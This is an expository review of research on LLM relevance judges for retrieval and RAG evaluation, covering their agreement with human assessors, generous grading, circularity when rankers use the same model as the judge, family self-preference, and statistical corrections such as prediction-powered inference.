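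The study ranked 15 retrieval systems by nDCG@10 and by mean reciprocal rank. For both measures, rankings based on the models' labels often had a tau above 0.90 with the ranking based on the combined human labels, though the confidence intervals sometimes extended below 0.90. In some cases, a model's ranking was closer to the combined human ranking than a single auditor's was. This is strong evidence in the models' favour, because the combined labels included each auditor's own.

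Fernandes and Pereira tested Jev, a newer kind of judge, on two collections with human labels. Jev, which TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026, picks from a set of allowed answers instead of writing text. It matched the human label on 55% of the pairs in NormasTCU and 65% in Ulysses-RFCorpus, a collection of Brazilian legislative proposals. Tau was between 0.90 and 0.93 for both collections.

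Fernandes and Pereira treat rankings with a tau of at least 0.9 as equivalent, following Voorhees's argument that human assessors agree no more closely than that. The meaning of this threshold depends on which systems are compared. In NormasTCU, eight of the 15 systems were versions of BM25 with different settings or text fields. Although tau was 0.92, the system ranked eighth by human labels fell to eleventh by Jev's, so someone choosing between those systems would have received different advice depending on which labels were used.

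### Generous labels

LLM judges usually give higher grades than people do. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), four small open models relabelled the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4 billion), Mistral (7 billion) and Qwen3 (8 billion). Depending on the model and year, 45% to 67% of their grades were higher than the human ones, and only 5% to 12% were lower. Most errors were mild. The models often graded irrelevant passages as somewhat relevant but rarely gave them the top grade.

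The models' confidence did not help identify the errors. When a model wrongly counted a passage as relevant, the average probability it assigned to its grade was between 0.87 and 0.99, about the same as when it was right.

GPT-4o shows the same tendency. Upadhyay and colleagues found that in the 2024 RAG track, UMBRELA and the assessors both gave the top grade to 263 passages, but the assessors graded another 384 of UMBRELA's top-graded passages one level lower. One question was about what Marius changed in the Roman Empire. A passage of quiz clues described him accurately without naming him. UMBRELA inferred who it was about and gave it a 3, while the assessor gave it a 0.

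Human assessors sometimes grade more generously than UMBRELA. For a question about high cancer rates "on the east coast", an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. UMBRELA gave it a 0, and Upadhyay and colleagues agree with the lower grade.

If a judge is equally generous to all systems, their order can stay the same, but the differences between them may disappear. Suppose one retriever returns three passages that explain why a bridge closed and two that only mention the bridge, while another returns four that explain the closure and one that only mentions the bridge. Strict labels give them precisions of 0.6 and 0.8. A judge that accepts any passage mentioning the bridge gives both a precision of 1.0. Graded measures can preserve the difference if the judge gives the less useful passages a lower grade.

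This may explain why the models' labels in *NormasTCU* ranked systems less reliably by precision@10 and recall@10 than by nDCG@10. The paper recommends against using those labels for precision or recall. Recall did agree well in the 2024 RAG track, but it covered the top 100 passages there, so a few wrong labels had less effect.

How generously a judge grades also depends on the collection. Fernandes and Pereira's counts show that Jev graded 283 of the 812 pairs in NormasTCU (35%) higher than the auditors did and 84 (10%) lower. In Ulysses-RFCorpus, it graded 15% of the pairs higher than the human expert did and 20% lower. A team therefore cannot correct a judge's scores by subtracting a fixed amount measured on other documents.

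Some of these biases could affect systems unequally. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite passages without changing their meaning. Switching between active and passive sentences made little difference to the grades, but summarising the passages consistently lowered the grades. A judge with this bias could favour a retriever that cuts documents into long chunks over one that returns the same facts in short ones, and testing on more questions would not remove that advantage.

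### Two years of podcast searches

The closest thing to a test of such biases is a study of podcast transcript search, *Revisiting Human-vs-LLM judgments using the TREC Podcast Track* (Mansour, Culpepper and colleagues, 2026). It used GPT-4o and four smaller open models to relabel 18,284 pairs of queries and two-minute segments from TREC's 2020 and 2021 podcast tracks. Each track had 50 topics, with 28 systems in 2020 and 27 in 2021.

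| Judge | Tau, 2020 | Tau, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Mistral Small | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion parameters) | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The same models, used on the same podcast collection, agreed well with the human assessors in 2020 but poorly in 2021. In 2020, the three best systems kept their places whichever model judged them. In 2021, the best system by human labels fell four to six places, and the system in 15th place moved into the top five.

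Mansour and colleagues suspect that some of the 2021 human labels are wrong. In 11.4% of the pairs from that year, the assessor gave a 0 while all five models gave at least a 2, compared with 2.5% in 2020. Three experienced retrieval researchers relabelled 22 of the pairs on which the assessors and the models disagreed most. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement. The researchers' alpha was 0.71 to 0.86 with the models' majority vote and −0.55 to −0.77 with the original assessors.

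This is good evidence that the assessors made mistakes on some of the extreme cases, but 22 pairs are too few to show that the models ranked the systems better in 2021. The assessors could also listen to the audio and read the text around each segment, which may have given them reasons for some labels that look wrong from the transcript.

The models may be biased towards systems that match the query's words and against purely dense retrievers. With Mistral Small's labels, BM25 rose from 16th to 11th place in 2020 and from 18th to 9th in 2021. Mansour and colleagues say the 2021 results need more research. Even a possible bias is a reason for a team replacing BM25 with a dense retriever to check the result with human labels.

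### Differences that look statistically significant

Researchers usually report whether the difference between two systems is statistically significant, that is, larger than chance variation between questions would easily produce. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, tested whether LLM labels lead to the same conclusions as human ones. They used GPT-4's labels for queries that human assessors had not reached in five Deep Learning tracks. They compared every pair of systems at the usual 5% level with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences on individual questions consistently favour one system.

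The table gives their results for nDCG. For the significance tests, they used random samples of GPT-4's queries so that both sides had the same number of queries.

| Track | Queries with human labels | Tau | Significant by human labels, also significant by GPT-4's | Not significant by human labels, but significant by GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 43 | 0.80 | 83% | 42% |
| 2020 | 54 | 0.90 | 94% | 37% |
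| 2021 | 53 | 0.87 | 91% | 36% |
| 2022 | 76 | 0.85 | 92% | 45% |
| 2023 | 82 | 0.88 | 93% | 67% |

Otero and colleagues call the cases in the last column false positives. With all of GPT-4's queries, false positives made up 54% to 94% of the pairs that were not significant by human labels. The researchers conclude that LLM labels are not ready to replace human labels in this kind of evaluation.

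The data do not justify the term "false positive", because a result that is not significant means that the test did not establish a difference, not that the systems are equally good. The human and GPT-4 labels also cover different queries, so the table mixes the effect of changing the judge with the effect of changing the queries. Two sets of human labels on different queries would also disagree about some pairs of systems, and Otero and colleagues do not report how many.

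Their warning is still justified, because a significance test allows for random variation but assumes that the labels are correct. Suppose two retrievers are equally good, but a judge's bias puts one ahead by 0.03, and the difference on single questions has a standard deviation of 0.20. Over 27 questions, the standard error is 0.038, so the lead looks like chance. Over 424 questions, the number that GPT-4 labelled for the 2021 track, the standard error is 0.20/√424 = 0.0097. The lead is now about three standard errors and appears highly significant. Cheap labels make it easy to add questions, which can make a biased result look more certain.

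### When a study tests only one system

Companies that build a RAG system often check a measure by correlating its scores with human scores for that one system. Brabant did this on 96 questions in French, with metrics from the libraries Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers from the retrieved passages, and two people graded them. Their grades correlated at 0.85. The paper does not name the model that the metrics used as a judge.

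Word-level recall had a correlation of only 0.35 with the human grades, while RAGChecker's claim recall reached nearly 0.7. Brabant doubts that claim recall measures retrieval alone, so the higher correlation may not make it the better measure of retrieval. Easy questions tend to get both good passages and good answers. A metric that measured only how easy a question is would therefore correlate with the human grades, yet it would give any two retrievers the same score.

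For example, such a metric might give 0.9 to every question that asks for a date and 0.4 to every question that asks for a full list. If people grade the answers to the first kind at about 4.5 out of 5 and those to the second at about 2.5, the metric's scores will correlate very strongly with their grades. If a retriever that returns random passages then replaces the original, the answers will get much worse, but the metric's scores will not change.

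Claim recall's strong correlation also doesn't support judging retrieval from the question alone, because claim recall requires a gold answer, though not reference spans. The same is true of DeepEval's contextual precision.

The sample is also small. With fewer than a hundred questions, a correlation of 0.35 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.5. The study is more useful for ruling metrics out, since a metric that barely correlates with the human grades is unlikely to measure what the team cares about.

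Brabant recommends testing at least two systems. An evaluator can then compare how a metric and people rank the systems on each question, and average the agreement over all the questions. A question's difficulty cannot affect the ranking for that question, because every system is tested on the same one. The average per-question tau of 0.553 in the 2024 RAG track is a result of this kind. It is lower than 0.890, but it is a better guide to whether a judge can tell good results from bad ones on a particular question.

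### Which decisions the evidence supports

A team can reasonably use an LLM judge to narrow down a large and varied group of retrievers. In the 2025 RAG track, whenever LLM judges scored two runs more than 0.04 apart in nDCG@30, human labels ranked them in the same order. This margin may not hold elsewhere, and the 2021 podcast results show how badly it could fail. A team can find a suitable margin for its own documents by labelling a few dozen questions by hand.

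Evaluators need human labels to choose between two strong retrievers with similar scores, or to claim that a new system significantly outperforms the best existing one. Without those labels, they have to accept that the test cannot separate the systems. Human labels are also important when the candidates differ in kind, such as a keyword retriever and a dense one, or in the length of the passages they return, because a judge's bias is most likely to favour one side in those cases.

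A judge's score for a single question is a reason to look at that question, but it isn't enough to decide which system handled it better. A team also should not report a judge's precision or recall as the share of passages that people would accept, since the judge may accept considerably more passages than users would.

Most of these studies used models from 2023 to 2025, so current judges may do better. A stronger model should make fewer random errors, but it may still be biased toward certain kinds of system. In the 2025 labelling task, GPT-5 agreed with the assessors less than the smaller GPT-OSS model did, so a team that changes its judge should repeat the comparison with human labels.

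## What happens when systems are built to score well

Most of the evidence that LLM judges and people rank systems similarly comes from systems that were not designed around the judge. Clarke and Dietz note that only a few runs in the 2024 RAG track used an LLM judge as part of the retriever. Developers have good reasons to add an LLM judge to the retriever, and the evaluation judge may then be scoring a list that the same model has already sorted.

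### Grading and ranking are the same task

A model that grades passages can also rank them. A developer has the model grade each of a retriever's top results and sorts them by grade, keeping the original order for ties. If an evaluator then scores the new ranking with the same model's grades, the evaluation is circular.

List B in the bridge example contains P2, P4, P5 and two irrelevant passages. Suppose the model used to judge relevance wrongly labels P5 irrelevant and one of the irrelevant passages relevant. A retriever that re-ranks with this model puts that irrelevant passage, P2 and P4 in its top three. Its precision@3 is 1.00 by the model's labels and 0.67 by correct ones. A retriever that puts P2, P4 and P5 first gets 0.67 by the model's labels and 1.00 by correct ones. The worse retriever scores higher in the evaluation because it makes the same mistakes as the model.

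*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) compares this to treating BM25's top ten documents as the relevant ones, which would give BM25 a perfect precision@10. Nobody would accept that as an evaluation of BM25, but the problem is harder to see with an LLM judge because its labels usually resemble human ones. Soboroff argues that a judge's labels set a ceiling on measured performance, and in practice a copy of the judge reaches that ceiling immediately.

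Circularity can also arise by accident, for instance when a developer trains a retriever on labels from the model that will later evaluate it. For the 2025 RAG track, Upadhyay and colleagues supplied ranked lists to groups that did not want to run their own search. They merged the results of two retrievers and re-ranked them in two stages, using RankQwen3-32B for the second. The track also used a Qwen3 model of the same size as one of its judges.

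### Re-ranking every run with UMBRELA

Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if every team did this. They took the runs submitted to the 2024 RAG track, re-ranked each one with the track's own UMBRELA labels, and scored the results with both UMBRELA's labels and the human assessors' labels. The table gives Kendall's tau between the system rankings produced by the two sets of labels, before and after re-ranking. The top systems are those that did best by the human labels.

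| Systems compared | Original runs | Re-ranked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

Among the top 60 systems, the share of pairs whose order differed between UMBRELA's labels and human labels rose from 8% to 18%. Twelve re-ranked systems had an nDCG above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels, which suggests almost no room for improvement. The same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 by human labels.

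The inflated scores are the clearest result. When a system sorts its results by UMBRELA's grades, they are in the ideal order by those grades. Its nDCG, computed from the same grades, can then fall below 1 only if the system missed other passages with high grades. The score no longer measures how well the system orders its results, which is much of what nDCG is for.

The falls in tau are harder to interpret. The tau of −0.40 means the two sets of labels agreed on the order of three of ten pairs, and a random ordering of five systems would do that badly about a quarter of the time. Among the top 20, the fall from 0.51 to 0.44 amounts to about seven of 190 pairs. Re-ranking also made the systems more alike, because the same grades sorted all of them, and any judge has trouble ordering systems with nearly equal scores. Clarke and Dietz did not score the re-ranked runs with a second set of human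 labels or an unrelated model, so their figures do not separate this effect from the judge's errors. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, which shares both authors, reports the same simulation on the same data, so it is not an independent test.

The simulation is also an extreme case, because the re-ranker and the evaluator used identical labels. A developer who copied UMBRELA's prompt would get slightly different grades on each run, and one who used another model would see larger differences.

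### When the gain is real

Re-ranking with UMBRELA also consistently raised scores based on human labels, so a developer who adds an LLM judge to a retriever may be improving it. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues encourage developers to do this, but object to using the same judge afterwards to measure the improvement.

Two runs that Clarke's team submitted to the 2024 track turned out very differently. For one, the team re-ranked the track's baseline run with a prompt from Arabzadeh and Clarke's work. This moved the baseline from 9th to 4th place by human labels and from 7th to 3rd by UMBRELA's, so the improvement was real and UMBRELA measured it about correctly.

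The team designed the other run, called uwc1, to exploit automatic evaluation. It pooled the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade them. GPT-4o then compared the highest-graded passages in pairs to set the final order. The run came 5th by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by human labels. With only UMBRELA's labels, both runs would have looked strong. People rated one much higher than the other, but the runs started from different lists and used the model in different ways, so comparing them cannot explain why.

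### Judges and rankers from the same family

A judge may also favour a re-ranker that is similar to it. Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, tested this with eight re-rankers from three families: monoT5 (220 million to 3 billion parameters), RankLLaMA (7 and 13 billion) and Rank1 (7 to 32 billion), which writes out its reasoning before deciding. Each re-ranker sorted BM25's top 1,000 results for the Deep Learning tracks. Each also judged all eight re-ranked lists and BM25's original ranking. For the judgments, the researchers either used a re-ranker's "true" or "false" output as a label or set a cut-off on its scores.

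Each judge tended to give the highest scores to its own list, followed by lists from its own family. For example, the smaller RankLLaMA judge ranked itself first and the larger one second, while the larger judge reversed the two. MonoT5 and RankLLaMA judges rated each other's families next and put Rank1 much lower, sometimes close to BM25 alone. Rank1 scored far above BM25 when measured with human labels. On the 2019 track, the smallest Rank1 model had a mean average precision of 0.40, compared with 0.25 for BM25.

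A judge is almost certain to rank its own list first. If a passage counts as relevant when the judge's score for it is above a cut-off, sorting by that score puts every relevant passage ahead of every irrelevant one. The judges' preference for related models is more informative, because nothing in the procedure forces it. Shared training data may contribute to this preference, although all eight re-rankers were trained on MS MARCO and the others still rated the Rank1 family poorly.

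An ordinary test against human labels would not have revealed the problem. On the runs submitted to the 2021 track, the largest monoT5 judge had a tau of 0.91 with the assessors for mean average precision, close to UMBRELA's 0.92. Across all of Meng and colleagues' tests, re-rankers matched or beat UMBRELA as judges in roughly 40% to 50% of cases. A team could reasonably choose a re-ranker as its judge on that evidence and then use it to compare other re-rankers, where its bias matters most.

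Human labels are imperfect here too, and may understate how good Rank1 is. In 2021, assessors had labelled only 71% to 78% of the passages in the Rank1 models' top tens, compared with at least 95% for the other re-rankers.

### Do LLM judges favour LLM rankers in general?

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, report that language-model judges show a clear bias towards rankers built on language models. They re-ranked BM25's top 100 passages for the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks with seven such rankers. They also sorted the same passages by their human labels to create artificial "oracle" rankings, then made worse versions by swapping good results with bad ones. Four Gemini models judged the lists with a version of UMBRELA's prompt. The table shows some of the nDCG@10 scores, using only passages that people had labelled.

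| Ranking | People, 2019 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2019 | People, 2020 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 | 0.483 | 0.719 |
| RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 | 0.696 | 0.899 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, comparing pairs | 0.747 | 0.947 | 0.699 | 0.933 |
| Oracle, best order | 0.892 | 0.864 | 0.871 | 0.824 |
| Oracle, first and last results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 | 0.764 | 0.776 |

Both oracles in the table beat every LLM ranker under human labels but lost to all of them under Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels. Over all 14 rankings, tau between this judge and people was only 0.08 in 2019 and 0.14 in 2020. Balog and colleagues conclude that LLM judges severely underestimate systems that do not use language models.

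That conclusion depends on the oracles, which are also circular. They were sorted by human labels, so they are bound to score well by those labels. The reversal shows that people and Gemini disagree about which passages are best, and that a list sorted by one's judgments scores worse by the other's. It does not show whose judgments are right, and assessors did make some mistakes on the 2019 track.

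BM25 is a fairer comparison because it used neither kind of label. The Gemini-based ranker beat BM25 by 0.241 in 2019 and 0.216 in 2020 when people judged the results, and by 0.235 and 0.214 when Gemini 1.5 Pro did. On these figures, the LLM judge gave the ranker no extra advantage, but the ranker's scores were close to the maximum of 1, which may have hidden one.

There is better evidence that Gemini models favor rankings made with Gemini models. Two of the rankers used the same method of comparing pairs, one with Gemini 1.5 Flash and the other with FLAN-UL2, an older open model. In 2020, the FLAN-UL2 ranker scored 0.019 higher under human labels, but the Flash ranker scored 0.028 higher when Flash was the judge and 0.016 higher when Gemini 1.5 Pro was. The difference between the two rankers was not significant in either year under human labels. It was significant in both years under Pro's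 labels, so a researcher using those labels could have published it as an improvement.

The bias did not extend to the wording of passages. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro then graded both versions, and it gave slightly more low grades to the rewritten passages than to the originals.

Studies of written answers have found that model judges somewhat favor answers from their own model or family. After adjusting for answer quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) finds that GPT and Claude judges tend to score answers from their own families higher. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted contradictions in the source passages that models used to write answers, then had different judges check the same answers against the original passages. When an answer had avoided the planted error, the judge from the same model as the writer flagged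 it 4.3 percentage points less often than the other judges did (95% interval: 2.0 to 6.6). These results support the idea of family preference but do not measure its size in retrieval, where the passages usually have human authors.

### References can become targets too

Checking passages against human-written nuggets may not break the circle, because a language model may be able to guess the nuggets even if the retriever does not have the list. If asked what a report on a closed bridge should contain, a model would probably list the cause, the date and the replacement, which covers most of the gold answer in the bridge example. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues call such items predictable secrets. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) found that RAG systems could reach near-perfect scores of 0.97 to 0.99 when elements of the evaluation, such as its human-written nuggets, leaked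 or could be predicted.

A retriever that guesses nuggets is doing its job if it works out what a user needs and finds passages on each point. But it may cover the predictable facts and neglect the rest. A system that guessed all four facts in the gold answer could score 1.00 without finding the ship strike. So far, guessing seems to help retrieval only slightly, since predicted nuggets barely raised subtopic recall in Tu and colleagues' test.

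To test how predictable a list of nuggets is, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues suggest having a model guess the nuggets, replacing the real ones with its guesses, and checking whether the systems still rank in the same order. If they do, the human-written list adds little protection. Nuggets that a model drafted and people only edited are likely to be easier to guess.

Published relevance labels can leak as well, since a language model may have trained on them. A system built on that model could then score better on the old questions than on new ones. Comparing its scores on old and freshly labelled questions would show whether this had happened.

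### Using a separate judge

The simplest precaution is to evaluate with a model family that none of the systems under test use. This is practical because teams have a choice of judges. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* found that, with UMBRELA's prompt, DeepSeek V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, while Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters did slightly worse and smaller models worse still. That test used ordinary runs, however, so it doesn't show that changing the judge removes circularity.

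Meng's results suggest that the protection is incomplete, because monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges favoured each other's families. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues propose, but do not test, having several models vote on each label and leaving out the vote of any model related to the system being scored. Different panels would then judge different systems, so a system could gain just because its panel was more lenient.

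The 2025 RAG track is somewhat reassuring. Judges from several model families, taken together, ranked its runs much as people did, even though LLM re-rankers were in use and had produced the lists the organisers supplied. But nobody compared the same runs with and without re-ranking, so this was not a controlled test.

Some teams keep the same judge and rely on the comparison being fair. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 wrote and judged every answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged a subsample of 50 queries. The paper argues that GPT-5.1's bias towards its own writing cannot favour either of two pipelines when it wrote the answers for both. This argument works for writing style, but it would fail for retrieval if one pipeline used GPT-5.1 to re-rank passages and the other did not.

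### Hiding the test and bringing people back

Keeping the judge's identity, prompt and nuggets secret makes it harder to tune a system to them. Dietz, Li and colleagues recommend platforms that run submitted systems without revealing the test materials. Secrecy helps less when a system resembles the judge without having copied it. The uwc1 run came 5th with a different prompt from UMBRELA's, so hiding the exact wording would not have prevented that result. But both used GPT-4o, and no published comparison shows how uwc1 would have done if the organisers had secretly used a different model.

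Fresh human labels are the strongest safeguard, because they can reveal a gain that exists only in the judge's scores. They exposed uwc1 and the inflation in the re-ranking simulation. Dietz, Li and colleagues give another example from TREC 2025. In one track, an LLM judge scored their systems between 0.97 and 0.99 for how well citations supported the text. In another, human assessors scored their systems between 0.59 and 0.80. The tracks had different questions and scoring rules, so the gap is not an exact measure of the judge's error, but the human scores showed differences between systems that the LLM judge's scores did not.

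Human checks work only if reviewers do not simply defer to the model's labels. To test this, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues suggest inserting deliberately wrong labels and measuring how many a reviewer catches. If a reviewer misses most of them, the review adds little to the model's labels.

### What would settle the matter

The missing test is a version of Clarke and Dietz's simulation with more than one judge. An experimenter would re-rank the same runs with GPT-4o's grades, then score them with GPT-4o, with an unrelated model, and with two independent groups of assessors. Agreement between the two groups would show how well any judge could order such similar systems. If the unrelated model agreed with people about as well as the groups agreed with each other, using a judge separate from the re-ranker would be enough. If it agreed with people no better than GPT-4o did, the two models would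 probably share the errors that affect the ranking.

A closer look at individual passages would show whether they do. The experimenter would collect passages that a re-ranker had moved into its top ten but people had labelled irrelevant, and give them to a judge from the re-ranker's family and to judges from other families:

shared error = (share accepted by the related judge) − (share accepted by unrelated judges)

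If the related judge accepted 40 of 100 such passages and the others accepted 25 on average, the shared error would be 15 percentage points. Repeating this for every pair of judge and re-ranker would separate family preference from general leniency. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses such a fully crossed design for written answers. People would have to label every top-ten passage to avoid the missing labels that may have lowered Rank1's scores.

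A large shared test, designed partly to study circularity and self-preference, is already under way, though mainly for written answers. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that collects new RAG systems from TREC and has LLM judges score them before the human assessments are public. In its pilot, a Llama judge came slightly closer than a Qwen judge to one track's official ranking by nugget coverage, with a tau of 0.69 against 0.67. However, the official scores came from another Llama model, so the ranking was not independent of the Llama judge's model family.

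TREC's *Call for Participation* lists AutoJudge among the seven tracks for 2026. According to TREC Auto-Judge, submissions closed on October 14, 2026, and the comparison with human assessments will follow the TREC conference. That comparison should show how well current judges rank current systems, but measuring how circularity affects retrieval would still require scoring the same runs with and without the judge inside them.

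## Combining the two and choosing between them

A team that can afford gold answers for only 200 questions can still use the thousands of others its users have asked. An LLM judge can score the retrieval results for all of these questions without references. On the 200 with gold answers, the team can measure how far the judge's scores are from those that people give using the references.

### Correcting the judge with a small sample

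Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and four colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two sets of scores:

estimate = (judge's mean on all questions) + (mean of human score minus judge's score on the labelled questions)

Suppose a judge finds that a retriever's passages cover 80% of 10,000 questions. People check another 200 questions, drawn at random from the same source, and find that the passages cover 66% of them. The judge's figure for the same 200 questions is 78%. The correction is 0.66 − 0.78 = −0.12, so the corrected estimate is 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68.

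The uncertainty has two parts, one for each sample. With n labelled questions and N judged ones:

variance of the estimate = variance(human − judge)/n + variance(judge)/N

The judge accepted 30 lists that people rejected and rejected 6 that people accepted. The human label minus the judge's score is −1 for 30 questions, 1 for 6 and 0 for the other 164, so its variance is 36/200 − 0.12² = 0.1656. The variance of the judge's scores is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. The variance of the combined estimate is 0.1656/200 + 0.16/10,000 = 0.000844, which gives a 95% interval of ±0.057. The 200 labels alone would give 0.66 ± 0.066. To reach ±0.057 without the judge, people would have to label about 266 questions, so using the judge saves the team about 66 labels.

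A better judge narrows the interval because its scores differ less from the human ones. In the table, the disagreements on the 200 questions change but the estimate stays at 0.68.

| Judge accepts, people reject | Judge rejects, people accept | Correction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | −0.12 | ±0.057 |
| 15 | 3 | −0.06 | ±0.042 |
| 24 | 0 | −0.12 | ±0.046 |
| 18 | 18 | 0 | ±0.060 |
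| 50 | 26 | −0.12 | ±0.084 |

A judge that consistently scores too high does little harm, because the formula subtracts its bias. The judge with 18 errors in each direction has no bias, yet its interval is wider than that of the judge with 24 errors in one direction. The judge in the last row is so inconsistent that the team would do better using the labels alone.

A later version of the method, PPI++, guards against bad judges by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula. With a weight of 0, the judge's scores have no effect. In the original example, the best weight is about 0.66, which gives an estimate of 0.673 ± 0.053. For the erratic judge, the best weight is about 0.09.

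The correction can add only information that the people had. If they read just the question and list B from the bridge example, they may overlook the missing ferry as easily as the judge does, and the estimate will still be too high. They can correct for missed evidence only if they have a gold answer or nuggets, or search the collection themselves. The method also corrects only the average, so it does not show which of the 10,000 scores are wrong.

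### Each system needs its own labels

A correction measured on one retriever may be wrong for another. In the example, the judge accepted 30 of the 68 lists that people rejected (44%) and rejected 6 of the 132 that they accepted (5%). With the same error rates on a retriever whose true coverage is 0.50, the judge's estimate would be about 0.70. Subtracting the correction of 0.12 would give 0.58, which is still 0.08 too high, because a retriever that fails more often produces more bad lists that a lenient judge can accept.

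For the same reason, the correction can remove the inflation caused by circularity, provided people label a sample of each system's own results. The judge may then add little precision, because it gives high scores to nearly every list from a system built around it.

### Tests on retrieval

In *ARES*, Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023) applied the correction to RAG. Their tool uses a language model to write questions from a team's passages, trains a small judge on them, and corrects the judge with human labels. For each of six datasets, they built nine mock systems whose share of relevant passages rose from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points. With 300 labels, the correction raised Kendall's tau for passage relevance to between 0.83 and 1.00 on five datasets and left it at 0.94 on the sixth.

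Nine systems form 36 pairs, and each of the five gains amounts to one more pair in the right order. It is also unclear why the order improved. The same 300 labels were used for every system, and in the basic formula a shared correction moves all the scores by the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged.

The intervals are better evidence for the method. On ten real RAG systems, they contained the true value more than 95% of the time and averaged 7.4 points in width for passage relevance. The labels had to come from people, however. Using 500 GPT-4 labels instead lowered tau for passage relevance by 0.05 to 0.16 on the three datasets tested.

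Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I*, tested the intervals on ordinary retrieval collections, using Flan-UL2, an open model, to judge BM25's results. On the Deep Learning tracks, BM25's DCG@10 was 12.93 with the model's labels and 8.25 with human labels. They then drew random samples of human-labelled queries 500 times and counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true score.

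Prediction-powered inference reached the 95% target with fewer than 20 labelled queries on the Deep Learning data and fewer than 40 on Robust04. A standard method that resamples the human labels needed at least 40 on the Deep Learning data and was still just short of the target with 100 on Robust04. The correction made the stated uncertainty more trustworthy but did not make the score more precise, since the prediction-powered intervals were wider than the standard ones on the Deep Learning data and about equal on Robust04.

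Oosterhuis and colleagues got narrower intervals from conformal risk control than from prediction-powered inference. Conformal risk control shifts the judge's grades up and down until the resulting range contains the human score often enough on the labelled queries. It needed slightly more labels (fewer than 50, compared with fewer than 30 for prediction-powered inference). Unlike prediction-powered inference, it can also give an interval for a single query, which helps a team decide which results to inspect.

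In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) used the correction to choose between three versions of a shopping search engine in India. One left queries unchanged, and two had a model rewrite queries that mixed Hindi and English. Experts spent two hours labelling results for 100 queries, and Claude 3 Sonnet judged another 8,400. The corrected precision@4 was highest for the simpler rewriting method. In a live test with customers, that method also raised daily sales more, by 4.07% compared with 1.74% for the other rewriting method.

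The 100 human labels alone would have led to the same choice. They ranked the simpler method first at all three depths tested, under both strict and loose definitions of relevance. The corrected estimates ranked it first in only three of those six cases, and most of the gaps between the two rewriting methods were under half a point. The live test therefore supports the choice of version, but it does not show that using the judge's 8,400 queries improved on using the labels alone.

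The same researchers also tested 30 labelled queries from ESCI, a public shopping dataset. The standard error of precision@4 was 4.45 points with the labels alone and 3.50 when they added Sonnet's judgments of 60,000 queries. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, repeats this result, but another table in *PRECISE* gives 4.45 for the same setting, which would mean no gain. Both papers find little benefit beyond about 100 judged queries per label. This follows from the formula, because the judged questions contribute only 2% of the variance in the worked example, so money is better spent on more labels than on more judging.

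The method also depends on how the team picks the labelled questions. Divekar warns that the correction can degrade if the labelled questions come from a different distribution than the judged ones, for example because users' queries have changed since the labelling. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions assume earlier results did not influence which items people labelled. A team that labels only suspicious cases needs a random sample as well.

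### Dividing the labelling between people and models

At TREC's 2024 RAG track, the organisers tested two ways to reduce assessors' work. In both, UMBRELA removed the passages it graded 0, which cut the pools by about 40%. Assessors then labelled the rest, in one case without seeing UMBRELA's grades and in the other by correcting them. The resulting system rankings agreed with those from fully manual labels no better than rankings from UMBRELA's labels alone did. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the human work brought no obvious benefit over fully automatic labels.

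The design does not fully support that conclusion, because each method covered a different set of 27 to 30 questions. Differences between the questions can change the rankings, which could hide a real improvement in the labels. Removing passages is also risky, because nobody sees a relevant passage that the model wrongly graded 0. Such errors are plausible, since assessors who corrected UMBRELA's grades raised 75 passages from 1 to 3.

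*Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (Otero and Parapar, 2026) divides the labeling by rank. People label the top three documents from each system, and a model labels the rest of the top ten. Using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the researchers tested how well the combined labels preserved the official conclusions about which pairs of systems differ significantly. The table gives the Matthews correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance.

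| Labels used | Deep Learning 2019 | Deep Learning 2020 | TREC-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's labels only | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| With model labels, no examples | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
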